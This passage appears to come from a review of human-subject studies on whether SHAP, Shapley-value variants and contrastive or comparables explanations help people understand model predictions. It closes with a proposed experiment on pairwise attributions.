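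These percentages combine users of both tools, so they do not measure how well people read SHAP charts alone. SHAP users did worse than GAM users on factual questions about the charts, though the two groups also saw different models. Describing an axis in writing is hard, so some people may have understood more than they wrote.

Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for about half the survey participants so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or less willing to deploy it.

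### Judging whether a prediction is correct

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people spot a model's mistakes. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly classified ten people as high earners, judging each case first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A further test ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points, but it may understate the uncertainty because it treated 978 pairs of answers as independent although each student gave about ten.

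The students saw the model's average score both times, so knowing the baseline for the SHAP values did not make the values useful for this task.

In a second experiment, 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics. It found no significant effect either, but the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them. SHAP did change what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 2 of 20 who did not see them.

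Weerts and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, in which similar explanations helped people predict a model's output. The two results are compatible because someone can know exactly how a model reached a score without knowing whether the score is right.

### Eight versions of Shapley values

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, used this kind of task again with a wider range of explanations. Their 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. Together they reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets about card fraud, credit, income and the health of pregnant women.

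For each case, participants saw the model's score, the feature values and usually an explanation. The explanation combined a bar chart of the four largest Shapley shares with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

The versions differed in what replaced a missing feature. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the shares quickly, and the last column gives the average percentage of cases in which a network picked the same top feature as a direct calculation.

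| Replacement for missing features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Random values from the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Values from real cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
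| Values from cases that match the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Values from constructed counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

No version significantly changed accuracy, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine. The rise in confidence is a bad sign, but it does not prove that people accepted more of the model's mistakes.

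The audit gives no good evidence that explanations make people more accurate, but it can't rule out a useful improvement. The version with the best result had an odds ratio of 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to being right between 71% and 84% of the time with one.

The last column shows that the two versions that increased confidence the most, conditional replacement and constructed counterfactuals, were also the least accurately estimated. On average, the networks for the counterfactual version got the top feature wrong in nearly half of cases. These errors did not stop people from feeling more confident, but they mean the audit provides little evidence about how people would respond to exact shares of these two kinds.

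The version in the last row is the closest to comparing a refused applicant with accepted ones, and people tended to find it confusing. Their confusion may not count against Merrick and Taly's approach, because the study was blinded and every version had the same interface, so people weren't told that the shares were for a different question. To test a contrastive explanation fairly, researchers would need to tell people what the comparison was.

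The researchers also checked whether computed quality measures predicted people's responses. These included how few features received most of the credit and how quickly the model became uncertain when the top-ranked features were removed. None was positively associated with clarity or confidence. The version in the last row concentrated credit on the fewest features and scored best on a test that restored the most important features first, but it was among the most confusing.

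This is a good reason not to treat such measures as evidence that people like or trust an explanation. It is still unknown whether the measures predict understanding, because people rated clarity and confidence themselves. Someone can call a chart clear and still misread it, as many of the data scientists in the 2020 study probably did.

### Explanations that compare cases

None of the eight versions used another real individual as the reference. Xu and colleagues call their appraisal-style explanations more intuitive. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on people. The method starts from a comparable home and changes one feature at a time until it matches the home in question, showing how each change affects the price. Going from house D to house A, it might add $30,000 for the rooms and then $80,000 for the grade. This sequence is one of the routes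 that a pairwise attribution averages over.

In the main study, 330 people estimated actual house prices or salaries by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Everyone saw one to four comparable cases per estimate. Some saw only these, while others also saw a linear regression, simple linear adjustments or a step-by-step trace. People with the trace made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other groups. Linear adjustments gave no clear advantage over unadjusted cases, so the trace's benefit seems to depend on following the model's behaviour more closely.

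Of these studies, this one comes closest to a question about two individuals, but it measured participants' estimates of the actual value, not their understanding of the score gap. The trace groups also saw an estimate based on the adjusted cases and could copy it. In a smaller preliminary study, one participant said they followed the adjusted price after checking that the adjustments went in sensible directions.

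The adjustments may also explain the gap between two scores poorly. In an example from the study's interface, they sum to −$29,200, but the model's predictions for the two homes differ by −$49,800. One adjustment adds $44,800 for being 0.05 miles closer to downtown. A pairwise attribution would sum to the model's gap, though people might find some of its shares just as strange.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked changing one feature at a time, which matches how they work. One objected that the intermediate homes have no market prices. The same objection could be made to the blended inputs in a pairwise attribution.

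Other studies of contrastive explanations are less directly relevant, and their results are mixed. For *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) surveyed 698 people in 2022, asking them to rank six written explanations of an automated decision. Complete explanations, which listed every cause, ranked highest overall, contrary to the theory that people prefer a few selected causes. For a refused loan, however, people preferred a comparison with someone who had been approved, or a statement of what would have changed the decision. The comparison involved two individuals but didn't show how much each factor contributed to the difference in their scores. The survey also measured only whether people thought they would understand an explanation, without testing whether they did.

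*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports a similar split for software agents that act on beliefs and goals. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in some scenarios and full ones in others, and they did not rate the contrastive ones higher for quality. The contrastive explanations compared an agent's possible actions rather than the scores of two inputs.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) measured learning, which is closer to understanding than preference is. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, they explained why an AI system's choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' decision-making skills more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. The study compared the AI's choice with a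 predicted human decision, rather than one individual's score with another's, but the result still supports the idea from norm theory that a good explanation addresses what the person expected.

### A test of the actual question

A short search found no study that gave people pairwise attributions and tested whether they understood why one input scored higher than another. It also found none that compared SHAP explanations with and without a stated reference. Such a study could show people pairs of homes scored by a model and randomly assign each person to one of five groups:

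- The two homes and their scores, with no explanation.
- The SHAP values for each home, with the average score stated.
- The pairwise attribution, with the other home named as the reference.
- The same pairwise shares, labelled only as "importance".
- The scores of several blended homes, with no shares.

The questions should have answers that come from the model. Participants could predict which of two new homes the model would score higher, and by roughly how much. They could also say whether a feature with the same value in both homes contributes directly to the gap. Asking which feature has the largest share would only test whether people can read a chart, and it would favour the groups that see the shares.

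A further question could ask what house D would cost with A's rooms, to check whether people mistake shares for forecasts. Someone who answers $90,000 instead of $80,000 has probably added the rooms' share to D's price.

Pairwise attributions would pass if people who saw them with a named reference answered more questions correctly than both the SHAP group and the group with no explanation, without becoming more confident in their wrong answers. If the group with unlabelled shares did equally well, naming the reference would matter less than Merrick and Taly suggest. If people learned at least as much from the blended homes' scores, there would be little reason to show an average over orders.

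A study that found no difference would be evidence against pairwise attributions only if it was large enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit. With about 350 people per group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct on a single question. Ruling out a gain of more than 5 percentage points would require a larger sample, or several questions per person and an analysis that accounts for repeated answers from the same person.

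People paid a small amount to compare unfamiliar homes may not care about the answer, so a second stage should recruit people who were recently refused credit. Before seeing any explanation, each person would write down whom or what they were comparing themselves with. Researchers could then randomly give them an attribution that used either this comparison or the average applicant, and test them as in the first stage. If most people had no particular comparison in mind, a lender would have to choose one for them, even if they understood the resulting attribution perfectly.
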